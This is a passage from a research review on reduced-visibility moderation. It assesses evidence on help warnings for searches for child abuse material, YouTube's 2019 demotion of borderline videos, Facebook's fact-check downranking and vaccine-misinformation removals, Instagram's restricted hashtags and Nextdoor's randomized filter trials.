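Some evidence suggests that treatment can do this. *Engagement in a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* describes a 2022 trial of Prevent It, an online program with human support, whose participants came mainly from dark-web forums. The 76 people who used the program reported a small but statistically significant fall in weekly viewing compared with 78 people who used a placebo version. The trial was small and relied on self-reports. Still, the participants were committed seekers, and a change to Google's results would hardly have affected them.

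In the survey by Nurmi and colleagues, 48% of users of child sexual abuse material said they wanted to stop, but only 14% had ever sought help, and about three quarters of those who sought it had not been able to get it. People who want to change may be more willing to answer a questionnaire, so the true share who want to stop is probably lower. Even so, the shortage of help suggests that better links to it could make a difference.

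So far, few people follow the links to help services. Of the sessions with Google's new box, 0.73% included a click on one. In Britain, where the old box already had a link to help, the new design raised the share of sessions with a click from 0.5% to 1.7%, so presentation probably affects how many people click. Pornhub displayed its chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 490 visits to the website of Stop It Now, a British support service, and at least 68 calls or chats. Some people who got in touch wanted treatment, and others wanted the staff to remove the warning from their screen.

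The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs Stop It Now, has since published larger totals. Over two years, warnings on search engines, social networks, pornography sites and some AI chatbots appeared more than 70 million times, and 682,730 people clicked through to the charity's help, according to Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted*. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Safeline, another British charity, that this "seems low". About one person clicked for every hundred warnings, but the share of people who clicked must be higher, because the same person can trigger many warnings.

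People who click a link to self-help may not change their behavior. The foundation reports that 81% of visits to its self-help pages were "engaged", a Google Analytics category that includes any visit longer than ten seconds. Nobody has followed people from a warning through treatment to see whether they view less abuse material a year later. Even a small success rate could be worthwhile, since a link costs little to add and each person who stops may have been viewing such material for years.

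Links to help on Google cannot reach people who no longer use it, but other search engines can also offer help. Nurmi and colleagues report that three dark-web search engines now answer searches for abuse material only with links to self-help programs. They also recruited their survey respondents through such search engines, and nearly half of those respondents said they wanted to stop.

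## YouTube's 2019 decision to stop recommending borderline videos

The 2013 changes at Google and Bing affected people who were searching for specific material. In 2019, by contrast, YouTube kept borderline videos in its search results but stopped recommending them to people who had not asked for them. People determined to find the videos lost very little, so most of the effect should have fallen on casual viewers. If casual viewers make up most of the audience, as defenders of reduced visibility believe, viewing should have dropped sharply and little of it should have moved elsewhere.

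### How YouTube chose the videos

When YouTube announced the policy on 25 January 2019, it said the change would apply to less than 1% of its content and would begin with a very small set of videos in the United States. Its examples were videos promoting phony cures for serious illnesses, claiming the earth is flat, or giving false accounts of the 11 September attacks. YouTube could still recommend a channel's videos to its subscribers, and anyone with a link could open them.

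People cannot watch every upload, so YouTube combined human raters with a classifier, a program that learns to sort videos using examples that people have rated. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from December 2019, says that up to nine people rate each video in the sample, using public guidelines, and that doctors advise on medical claims. The raters consider whether a video is misleading, intolerant or likely to cause harm. The classifier then labels the rest of the site's videos, and the recommender demotes those labeled borderline.

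YouTube disputes Mark Zuckerberg's claim that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking a platform's rules. In a 2021 post, YouTube said it had seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the earth is round. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos in an earlier change, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that result is typical, YouTube loses little or no watch time by demoting borderline videos.

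### What the 70% figure leaves out

In December 2019, YouTube reported an average drop of 70% in US watch time of borderline content "coming from non-subscribed recommendations", meaning suggested videos from channels the viewer does not subscribe to. The company compared 28 days in September and October 2019 with January, when it began to limit recommendations of borderline videos.

YouTube's 70% figure excludes time people spent on the same videos after a search, a click on another site's link, or a recommendation from a channel they subscribed to. YouTube said in 2021 that borderline content got most of its views from sources other than recommendations from channels viewers didn't subscribe to. Suppose, hypothetically, that these recommendations had supplied 40 of every 100 hours of borderline viewing. A 70% cut removes 28 hours, so total viewing falls by 28% if nothing else changes. If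 half of the lost hours return through searches and links, total viewing falls by only 14%, but YouTube could still report a 70% cut.

The figure also does not measure what people watched instead, and it counts only videos that YouTube identified as borderline. The company has not released the underlying data, as the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for a more open internet, complains in *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work*.

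### What outsiders could check

Outsiders cannot see watch time, but they can record what YouTube recommends. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid collected recommendations every day from October 2018 to February 2020. They started from the latest video on each of about 1,100 news and information channels and recorded the next 20 recommendations. They then used their own classifier to estimate how likely each of the day's 1,000 most recommended videos was to promote a conspiracy theory.

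The share of recommendations that led to conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and fell briefly to 3% around the start of June 2019. This broadly supports YouTube's claim, but the company's January baseline seems to have come soon after an unusual surge, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

The result was less encouraging when Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations shown alongside popular videos, which more people see. On that measure, conspiracy recommendations rebounded after May 2019 and ended only 40% below their level at the announcement. The researchers could not determine the cause, but they suggest that creators may have learned to get around the system, that YouTube may have been automating work staff had done by hand, or that it may have relaxed its criteria.

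YouTube seemed to act mainly against whole channels. Ten channels that had supplied more than a fifth of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of the five mixed ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones. Some of the rise in their share could be error, since about a fifth of the videos the classifier flagged were not conspiratorial when a person checked them.

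A team at Queensland University of Technology recorded a more abrupt change in recommendations of the "Alternative Influence Network", a set of mostly right-wing political channels that the researcher Rebecca Lewis identified in 2018. The channels' videos fell from 7.8% of the recommendations in the team's sample in the first two weeks of February 2019 to 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February, according to *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021). YouTube almost certainly changed something, because a gradual loss of public interest could hardly cause such a steep drop in a fortnight.

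Faddoul and colleagues collected recommendations without logging in, so they saw none based on a user's history. This omission matters most for people already interested in the material. After the 2020 presidential election, YouTube suggested up to three times as many videos about election fraud to the users most concerned about it as to the least concerned, according to *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

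### Did sharing move to Twitter and Reddit?

A video that YouTube no longer recommends can still spread if people post links to it. Buntain and colleagues therefore tested whether people shared such videos more on Twitter and Reddit after the announcement. They extracted the YouTube links from a sample of 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from October 2018 to May 2019, about four months on each side of the change.

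They followed four groups of videos. The first was the 6,752 conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had identified. The second was nearly 86,000 videos, conspiratorial or not, from the 80 channels that appeared most often in that list. The third was about 41,000 videos from the Alternative Influence Network. Videos from 65 mainstream news channels served as the comparison group because YouTube had no reason to demote them.

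For each group, the researchers fitted an interrupted time series of this form:

ln(*links today* + 1) = β₁ ln(*all YouTube links today* + 1) + β₂ ln(*links yesterday* + 1) + β₃ *after* + β₄ *days since*

*Links* means links to videos in that group, *after* is 0 before the announcement and 1 from then on, and *days since* counts the days since the announcement. β₃ measures a sudden jump or drop, and β₄ measures a change that builds up day by day. Including all YouTube links matters because on 1 February YouTube removed a feature that automatically posted creators' new uploads to Twitter, and links to every kind of video fell.

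| Group of videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos | fell 0.8% a day | fell 0.6% a day |
| Alternative Influence Network | fell 0.4% a day | fell 0.3% a day |
| All videos from conspiracy-oriented channels | no clear change | jumped about 16% |
| Mainstream news | rose 0.2% a day | jumped about 10%, then rose 0.1% a day |

Sharing of the conspiracy videos fell by about 0.7% a day across the two sites. In simple averages, their share of all YouTube links was 21% lower on Twitter after the announcement than before it, and 41% lower on Reddit. If committed viewers had made up for the missing recommendations by posting more links, sharing should have risen. A fall is plausible because people usually share what they have watched, and fewer were coming across these videos. Criminologists would call this a diffusion of benefits, because sharing fell on sites that had taken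 no action themselves.

But part of the fall may come from how Faddoul and colleagues chose the videos. They listed only videos that YouTube was recommending heavily, so a conspiracy video from April 2019 that YouTube never recommended would be missing, however often people shared it. As YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could join the list and the old ones aged, so counted sharing could fall even if people shared as many conspiracy videos as ever. The model also has no term for a trend that began before the announcement. Because a boom had just peaked, part of the measured effect may be a decline that was already under way.

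The evidence from the Alternative Influence Network is better in one respect, because that group included the channels' videos whether or not YouTube recommended them. Sharing of these videos on Twitter and Reddit did not jump after the sudden cut in mid-February. The clearest decline came only in May, and the three-month delay makes it harder to attribute to YouTube. The study is therefore decent evidence that viewers did not respond by sharing many more links on the two sites, but weaker evidence that the policy reduced sharing there.

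The study also measured links, not views, and left out Facebook, whose private groups would be a natural place to share such links. Buntain and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### What filled the empty slots

The 16% jump on Reddit is the most worrying result. Channels that specialized in conspiracy theories got more attention there, even as the specific videos that YouTube seemed to have demoted got less. Buntain and colleagues offer two explanations.

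Producers may have adapted to the policy by deleting their most extreme videos and making milder ones. There is a hint of this in the data. When the researchers collected these channels' uploads, about 370 conspiracy videos that should have turned up did not, and many of those they checked had become private or no longer existed. Zuckerberg would see this as the policy working as intended, since producers were no longer rewarded for approaching the line. Whether it reduces harm depends on how much milder the new videos are, and on whether they lead viewers to the same beliefs.

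The other explanation is that the recommender sends the same audience to similar videos, without any decision by the producers. YouTube still has to fill each slot that a demoted video leaves. If someone has just watched a video about a secret world government, the next-best match may well be another video from the same channel that falls just short of the classifier's threshold. This would explain the rise of channels that mix ordinary and conspiratorial videos, which Faddoul and colleagues observed.

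The age of the videos that gained shares could help distinguish replacement from adaptation. Replacement is more likely if viewers were sharing older videos that nobody had changed, and adaptation is more likely if they were sharing new, milder uploads. Buntain and colleagues did not compare the videos by age.

Part of the 16% increase may also reflect a general rise in sharing of news and commentary, since sharing of mainstream news videos on Reddit rose by about 10% at the same time. The remaining gap of six or seven percentage points is about as large as its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so chance could easily account for it. Replacement by near neighbors remains a reasonable worry, but this is weak evidence that it happened on a large scale.

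Producers can also earn money without YouTube's advertising. *Conspiracy Brokers* (Ballard, 2022) found that conspiracy channels were more than twice as likely as mainstream ones to make money outside the site. Of the sampled channels that could no longer earn from YouTube's advertisements, 53% linked to other sites where viewers could pay them. Such a channel still loses potential donors when YouTube stops recommending it, but a small, loyal audience can be enough to support it.

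### The comparison with deleting "Plandemic"

Buntain and colleagues argue that ceasing to recommend a video might avoid the backlash that deleting it provokes. Their example is "Plandemic", a film that made false claims about vaccines and the coronavirus and spread rapidly in early May 2020. YouTube and Facebook deleted it within days. Its supporters presented the main speaker as a whistleblower, and the deletions helped them claim censorship.

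Tweets linking to the original upload stopped almost at once. But people uploaded copies to YouTube and shared them for the rest of the month, and others linked to the film on BitChute, a video site with looser moderation and more hateful content. Buntain and colleagues suggest that much of this might not have happened if YouTube had merely stopped recommending the film.

That is possible, but one case cannot show it, because nobody knows how the film would have spread if YouTube had left it up. It was already spreading through links, which de-recommendation does not affect, and the original might have gained more viewers than the copies and the BitChute version combined. A chart of tweets shows how often people posted each link, not how many people watched, so it can't settle this. The film also appeared during a frightening pandemic, when demand was unusually high, whereas the 2019 policy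 mostly affected long-running theories with an existing stock of videos. And the researchers chose "Plandemic" as an illustration because a backlash had followed its deletion, so they would have had little reason to choose a deletion that nobody noticed.

After at least one large deletion campaign, by contrast, sharing of the targeted videos also fell on other sites. Following the 2020 election, YouTube began to remove videos alleging that fraud had decided the result. Alba (2021), in *YouTube's stronger election misinformation policies had a spillover effect on Twitter and Facebook*, reported New York University research showing that such videos made up about a third of election-related video shares on Twitter in November. Sharing then dropped sharply on both Twitter and Facebook. On Facebook, the proportion of shared videos containing such claims fell from 18% to 4% by 7 January, according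 to Tubefilter (2021).

This does not prove that deletion works better, either. Megan Brown, who worked on the research, pointed out that interest may have faded as Joe Biden's win became more certain. The removals also left fewer YouTube videos to link to. Because the researchers counted YouTube links, they could have missed people who switched to another video site. A fair test would randomly assign similar videos to deletion or de-recommendation and track both groups across several sites.

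### Who was still watching in 2020

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, observed what viewers did after the change. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations they saw. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The alternative list is broad enough to include Joe Rogan's podcast, which alone accounted for 12% of visits to alternative channels, so the audience for these channels differs somewhat from the audience for videos YouTube calls borderline.

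Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. The heaviest viewers tended to be people whose answers to a 2018 survey had shown hostility toward women.

Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative videos, and the corresponding figure for extremist videos was 85%. Preventing every remaining view by non-subscribers in 2020 would therefore have removed only about 7% of alternative viewing and 15% of extremist viewing. YouTube was also still recommending these videos to participants who watched them, and nearly half of the suggestions beside an alternative video led to another.

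Links from outside YouTube were the other main route. People came from another site, such as a search engine or a social network, for 52% of views of alternative videos, 47% of views of extremist videos and 42% of views of mainstream news videos. The type of site differed more than these shares did. About 9% of extremist views followed a visit to an alternative social network such as Gab, although few people use those networks.

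Chen and colleagues also looked for "rabbit holes", in which a recommendation leads someone to a more extreme kind of channel and they don't already subscribe to any channel of that kind. These made up 0.01% of all video visits, and 3% of participants experienced one. With an audience as large as YouTube's, 3% is still many people, and some of them may go on to subscribe.

The study has no data from before the 2019 change, so it can't show whether the policy removed casual viewers and left committed ones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues cite, had already found a similarly concentrated audience between 2016 and 2019, with 36% to 41% of views arriving from other sites. These channels may never have had many casual viewers. Or YouTube's recommendations may have drawn in people before 2019 who had subscribed by 2020, in which case the policy came too late for them.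 The extension also did not record viewing on phones.

In February 2022, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, wrote in the company's *Inside Responsibility* that borderline videos could still get views through sites that linked to or embedded them. YouTube had considered disabling the share button on these videos or breaking the links. Mohan worried that this might restrict users too much, because sharing a link is a more active choice than watching the next suggestion. Another option was a warning that viewers would have to click past.

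### The policy since then

By March 2021, YouTube had extended the demotion of borderline videos to every country where it operates. In an undated fact sheet, YouTube says it aims to keep views of borderline videos that come from non-subscribed recommendations below 0.5%. YouTube does not disclose which videos it demotes, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it applies the policy as strictly in 2026 as it did in 2019.

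YouTube has clearly loosened its rules on deletion, retiring those on Covid-19 misinformation and on claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reported that in September 2025, lawyers for YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told a US House committee that creators banned under those rules would get a chance to return. A pilot program opened on 9 October. According to Bloomberg's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025), it focuses on people banned for things the rules now allow.

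Creators must wait a year after a ban before applying for a new channel, and YouTube does not accept everyone. Those it accepts do not recover their old channel. According to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Lets Some Terminated Creators Request A New Channel*, they may re-upload earlier videos that comply with the current rules and may apply to earn money from them.

The pilot covers who may have a channel, not which videos YouTube recommends. Material that YouTube would once have deleted may now stay up as borderline content, in which case YouTube would have more videos to demote. No study yet appears to have examined whether the returning creators regain their audiences, or whether viewers who followed them to other sites come back. The returning creators start without their old subscribers, so if YouTube classifies their new videos as borderline, they will depend on searches and outside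 links to rebuild an audience.

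## Misinformation and banned hashtags on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook was more open than YouTube about what it demoted. Its outside fact-checkers published their verdicts, and it notified many of the people it penalized. Researchers could therefore work out which sites and groups Facebook was probably demoting and observe how they responded.

### How a false rating reduced a post's reach

Facebook began working with fact-checking organizations in December 2016. Lyons (2018) explained the system for the company in *Hard Questions*. Software picked out stories that users had reported or doubted in their comments. Fact-checkers then reviewed the stories and published articles about them. If they rated a story "false", Facebook placed it lower in the News Feed, showed the fact-checker's article beneath it and alerted anyone who tried to share it.

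Facebook also penalized pages and websites that kept sharing false stories by demoting everything they posted and stopping them from advertising or earning money on the platform. It announced in September 2020 that it would extend this rule to groups, and in May 2021 it extended the rule to individual accounts, as described in *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*.

Lyons wrote that a false rating reduced a story's future views "by over 80% on average". The figure comes from a 2017 email to fact-checkers by Jason White, Facebook's manager of news partnerships. BuzzFeed News (2017) obtained the email and noted that it contained no explanation of how Facebook had arrived at the number. Lyons did not explain the method either. In *New NYT: Facebook's fact-checking should be checked* (2017), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan complained that the public had been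 given little information beyond this figure.

Facebook did not say whether it had compared demoted stories with similar unrated stories or only with their own earlier traffic. The difference matters because most stories lose their audience within days anyway. White also told the fact-checkers that a rating commonly took more than three days and that most views came before it. So even if the 80% figure is right, demotion removed less than 40% of a typical story's total views. It had no effect on stories that fact-checkers never saw, and White admitted that there were many of these.

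*Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) provides a much smaller independent estimate. It found that fact-checking reduced a story's circulation on Facebook by about 8%, and that the whole effect came from stories rated "False". One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at the news agency AFP for 18 months from December 2021. He recorded details of 944 dubious stories, according to Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. The team used difference-in-differences to compare the stories that AFP checked with those it considered but did not check.

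The two figures are compatible because Facebook's measures later views of a demoted item, while the 8% measures the circulation of a whole story, including any copies Facebook failed to match. The whole story is the better unit for judging net harm, since demoting one copy achieves little if people see another. But AFP did not choose its stories at random. It dropped some because it could not find definitive evidence, and these may spread differently from clear hoaxes.

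### What repeat offenders did next

Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, studied Facebook's penalty for repeatedly sharing false information. A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could trigger the penalty, so the researchers looked for websites and groups that had shared at least two links rated false within 90 days. They also searched for group administrators who had posted Facebook's notice that their group's distribution was reduced.

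The researchers could not see how many people viewed each post, so they counted likes, shares and comments. While groups had two recent strikes, their engagement per post was a median of 31% lower than at other times. In groups whose administrators had posted the notice, engagement per post fell by 16% over the following month. For websites, engagement per article was 41% lower in one set of fact-checks and 47% lower in another.

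Some of this fall might have happened without a penalty, because fact-checkers tend to notice a group when one of its posts is spreading widely, and engagement would usually drop back afterwards. But an earlier study by two of the same researchers found no such drop among groups in 2019 and 2020, before Facebook applied the rule to them, so demotion probably caused much of the fall. The estimates may even be too low, because the researchers did not have Facebook's full list of strikes and must have counted some penalized periods as normal ones.

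The penalty did not noticeably change what the groups posted. Among 81 groups that had publicized the notice, the median number of posts fell from 14.4 to 11.9 a day, a difference that could be due to chance. About 10% of their links led to sites with low credibility ratings, both before and after. So the groups did not switch to more credible sources, but they also did not post more to make up for the lost reach.

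The researchers also found that total engagement with repeat-offender groups showed no downward trend during 2021. This is weak evidence that the audience returned, because Facebook began enforcing the rule against groups on a large scale in late February, so the 2021 figures include less than two months from before the change. Penalties also expired, so on any given day some of these groups were not being demoted. For websites, total engagement on Facebook rose until mid-2020 and then declined. It followed the same pattern on Twitter, which had no such program, so the policy probably did not cause the decline.

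Cagé and colleagues did find a change in behavior. A published fact-check more than doubled the rate at which people deleted posts about the story, and users whose posts were affected became less likely to share misinformation later. One explanation for the different results is that Cagé and colleagues also studied ordinary users, many of whom may have shared a false story by mistake. Vincent and colleagues studied administrators who had publicly complained about their punishment and were probably more committed.

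Facebook told group administrators that deleting false posts would help restore their group's distribution, so a group could share a hoax, collect the early views and then delete the post. Vincent and colleagues suggested that a deleted post should still count as half a strike. It is often impossible to tell who deleted a post. Cazzamatta (2026), in *From moderation to chaos*, followed up 2,053 fact-checks from eight European and Latin American countries and found that about 30% of the false content had disappeared, but could not determine whether Facebook or the original poster had removed it.

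### Vaccine pages and groups after the removals

When Covid-19 vaccines arrived, Facebook went beyond demotion and announced on 3 December 2020 that it would remove false claims about them, along with accounts that repeatedly made such claims. In February 2021 it extended the policy to all vaccines. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) examined public pages, where only administrators can post, and public groups, where any member can. They identified 206 anti-vaccine and 110 pro-vaccine pages and groups in November 2020, then compared activity on them up to February 2022 with a projection of the previous year's trend.

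| | Posts compared with earlier trend | Engagement compared with earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower | no clear change |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% lower | 33% higher |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% lower | 22% lower |
| Pro-vaccine groups | no clear change | no clear change |

Anti-vaccine groups had far fewer posts but more total engagement, and the average post drew roughly four times as much engagement as expected from the earlier trend. The result for anti-vaccine pages is much less certain. The best estimate is a 27% fall in engagement, but the data are compatible with anything from a 72% fall to a 90% rise. An early version of the paper, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022), reported that engagement had "repeatedly recovered" to its previous level. The published version claims only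 that the policies did not produce a sustained reduction.

The baseline is a bigger problem, because the projection rests on a year in which nobody could get a Covid vaccine, and a few weeks later governments were urging everyone to have one. Interest in anti-vaccine posts would probably have surged whatever Facebook did, so engagement that stayed on trend may still have been lower than it would have been without Facebook's actions. The comparison with pro-vaccine groups should correct for this, but it included only eight groups, and three had disappeared by the end. Compared with those groups, the rise in anti-vaccine groups was no longer statistically significant.

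There is some evidence that the remaining material became more misleading. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds that a post concerned severe reactions to Covid vaccines rose by 41%, and the odds that it promoted alternative medicine by 32%. Posts about conspiracy theories became less common. Similar topics also grew in anti-vaccine groups, but they grew more in pro-vaccine groups, so Broniatowski and colleagues do not attribute that increase to the policy. However, the software sorted posts by subject without checking whether they were false. Side effects were also bound to be discussed more once people were being vaccinated.

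Broniatowski and colleagues think removals had limited effect because Facebook offers several routes to the same material:

- Pages link to one another, so a follower who loses one page can easily find the next. Such links fell to 30% of the expected level, but the network of anti-vaccine pages did not break apart.
- Pages can run groups, and several pages and groups often posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other. If Facebook removed one copy, others survived. This coordination fell to 41% of its expected level and the network did split, but new groups then reconnected the pieces.
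- The News Feed promotes posts that provoke reactions. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020, and anti-vaccine posts then drew fewer angry reactions and more of the other kinds.

Broniatowski and colleagues suspect that anti-vaccine users adapted their reactions to the new formula. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because angry reactions would also fall and sad ones rise if posts shifted from general outrage to stories of people who had supposedly died. The evidence on links is stronger, since it shows that the network lost connections and formed new ones.

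Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common in both anti-vaccine pages and groups on Facebook. These sites moderate less, and Facebook's fact-checkers had no influence there. YouTube had started removing Covid misinformation in October 2020, so some of the links may have replaced YouTube videos that no longer existed.

Facebook had already objected to judging its progress by engagement. In Axios' *Engagement with untrustworthy Facebook content doubles since 2016* (2020), its spokesman Andy Stone called this "misleading" in response to a different study. His objection was reasonable, because a post can gain comments while losing viewers, but Facebook had the figures on views and could have published them. The DC Office of the Attorney General (2024) later used a subpoena to obtain about twenty of the company's internal studies on the subject, most of which had never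 been public.

Other critics thought the study might have missed some displacement. In *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation produced only temporary progress* (Hendrix, 2022), Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech pointed out that outsiders could not tell how much activity had moved to private groups. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory had seen anti-vaccine discussion move into general right-wing groups. In a study that follows only groups devoted to vaccines, that move would appear as a fall in posts, even if the new audience was larger and had never seen such claims before.

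### Respelled hashtags on Instagram

People can also get around a restriction by changing their vocabulary instead of moving elsewhere. Instagram stopped returning results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders, as Tumblr did with "#porn", and put warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied the effects in 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014.

Users began to misspell the restricted tags in ways that readers who knew the originals could recognize but Instagram's filter missed. The spellings became more elaborate over time, which is consistent with users trying to stay ahead of the moderators. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used the altered tags. Their posts also contained more references to self-harm and more signs of vulnerability.

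The restricted community reappeared under other names, where it was more active and its content was worse. This is one of the clearest cases of displacement in the research on moderation, and it also looks like intensification. But the people who learned a new spelling were probably already the most committed members, so the difference may come from selection rather than a change in behavior.

The comparison also does not show how many people stopped looking. A teenager who first searched for the ordinary word after the restriction would have found less, or seen a warning, and may not have known what else to type. Each new misspelling made the material harder for both moderators and newcomers to find. But a newcomer who found one member's account could learn the current spelling from the tags on a single post. Instagram could have measured how often this happened from its records of searches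 and views, which outside researchers could not see.

### Ending demotion in the United States

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its American fact-checking program in April 2025, three months after Zuckerberg announced the decision. It replaced the program with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and Meta publishes those that other users rate as helpful. A note adds context but does not reduce a post's reach, as a fact-checker's rating of "false" did. Meta also switched off automated systems that detected and demoted hoaxes. Futurism, citing the newsletter Platformer, reported that these systems had reduced the spread of viral misinformation by more than 90%, according to internal documents. Meta's head of global policy wrote that the company was "in the process of getting rid of most of these demotions".

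If demotion was reducing people's exposure to false stories, exposure should have risen after Meta stopped it in the United States. The rise should have been larger there than in other countries, where Meta kept demoting content. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* still describes reduced distribution in those countries.

In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) measured how much American adults saw from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught sharing falsehoods. These sources accounted for 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. But exposure was concentrated, and the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu explains in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that 23% of users received nearly 80% of this material. In a 2020 trial, the researchers removed these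 sources' posts from some volunteers' feeds for three months. Exposure fell by about 70%, with no measurable effect on the volunteers' beliefs or attitudes.

Facebook was already demoting repeat offenders in 2020, so the 1.1% reflects exposure with that penalty in force. It also includes only sources that fact-checkers had identified. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure "could increase considerably" now that the American program has ended. The increase might mostly affect casual viewers, because by August 2023 users could already opt out of having fact-checked content reduced in their feeds, according to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group.

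No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether exposure to false stories rose. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported a resurgence of viral hoaxes after a year but did not quantify it. eNCA's *Rise in 'harmful content' since Meta policy rollbacks* describes a survey of about 7,000 users that pointed to a surge in harmful content. The survey recorded what users noticed after a much-publicized change, and it covered hate speech as well as falsehoods.

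AFP's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta relaxed its rules. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* adds that the total number of comments rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. If "fourfold" refers to the number of abusive comments, abuse per comment rose by a little under 60%. That is still a large increase, but it concerns threats and hate speech, which Meta's fact-checkers never policed.

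Even a well-measured rise in false stories would be hard to attribute to the end of fact-checking. Meta was showing people more political content by then. Silverman (2025) reported in *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it's also offering bonuses for viral content* that the company was also expanding a scheme that pays creators for popular posts, which gave them a new reason to publish hoaxes. Researchers had also lost their main source of data when Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. Both the vaccine study and the repeat-offender study had relied on it.

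Meta says that Community Notes, its replacement for American fact-checkers, now label twice as many American posts a day as the fact-checkers did. The notes are often on different posts, however. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found a note on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X, where the system is older. Mantzarlis helped set up Facebook's original fact-checking program, so he is not a neutral observer. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, he also collected 6,519 published notes, about a quarter of which concerned US politics. He wrote in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (2026) that many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

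Notes may also do less to change people's habits. Cagé and colleagues found that users shared less misinformation after a professional fact-check, but *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no detectable drop after corrections by other users.

In Europe, fact-checkers still work with Meta, and the company still demotes false stories. Even so, Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found that Facebook accounts with low credibility received about nine times as many interactions per post as credible accounts of similar size. There is no matching American figure from before and after April 2025, so nobody can say whether that ratio would be higher if Meta stopped demoting false stories in Europe too.

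Meta is testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and may use them to replace professional fact-checking there, although its Oversight Board has urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). If Meta ends fact-checking in some countries before others, researchers may get a better test by tracking the same kinds of false story in both groups. They would need to start collecting data before the change, and Meta would need to release view counts.

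## Randomized trials of hiding and reordering posts

Most of the evidence from YouTube and Facebook does not come from randomized trials, which platforms seldom let outsiders publish. Nextdoor let outsiders publish its two trials of hiding offensive posts and comments, each with 100,000 users.

### Two filters on Nextdoor

In the 2022 US trial, Nextdoor enrolled members when they opened a thread containing a comment that qualified for filtering. Over the next 30 days, the half with the filter viewed only 12% fewer offensive comments than the other half. The filter could act on a comment only after another member had reported it, and by then many people had already read it. Grüning and Katsaros found no significant effect on eleven other measures, including visits, reading and posting.

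That filter may have been too weak to change behavior, so in November 2023 Nextdoor began a trial of a faster one in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. The new filter used Perspective to score English-language posts and comments from 0 to 1 almost as soon as they appeared. It hid those scoring at least 0.70 from the newsfeed and held back notifications about them. This was the trial that cut views of offensive posts by 95% without detectably changing how much offensive content people wrote. Visits, reading and posting in general did not detectably change over 60 days either. A longer follow-up of 40,000 participants gave the same result.

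Grüning and Katsaros see some good news in this. Platforms worry that hiding provocative posts will drive visitors away, but the researchers detected no drop in visits. Visits should have fallen if many members had left to find arguments elsewhere. However, the result does not support the hope that a calmer feed would make people behave better.

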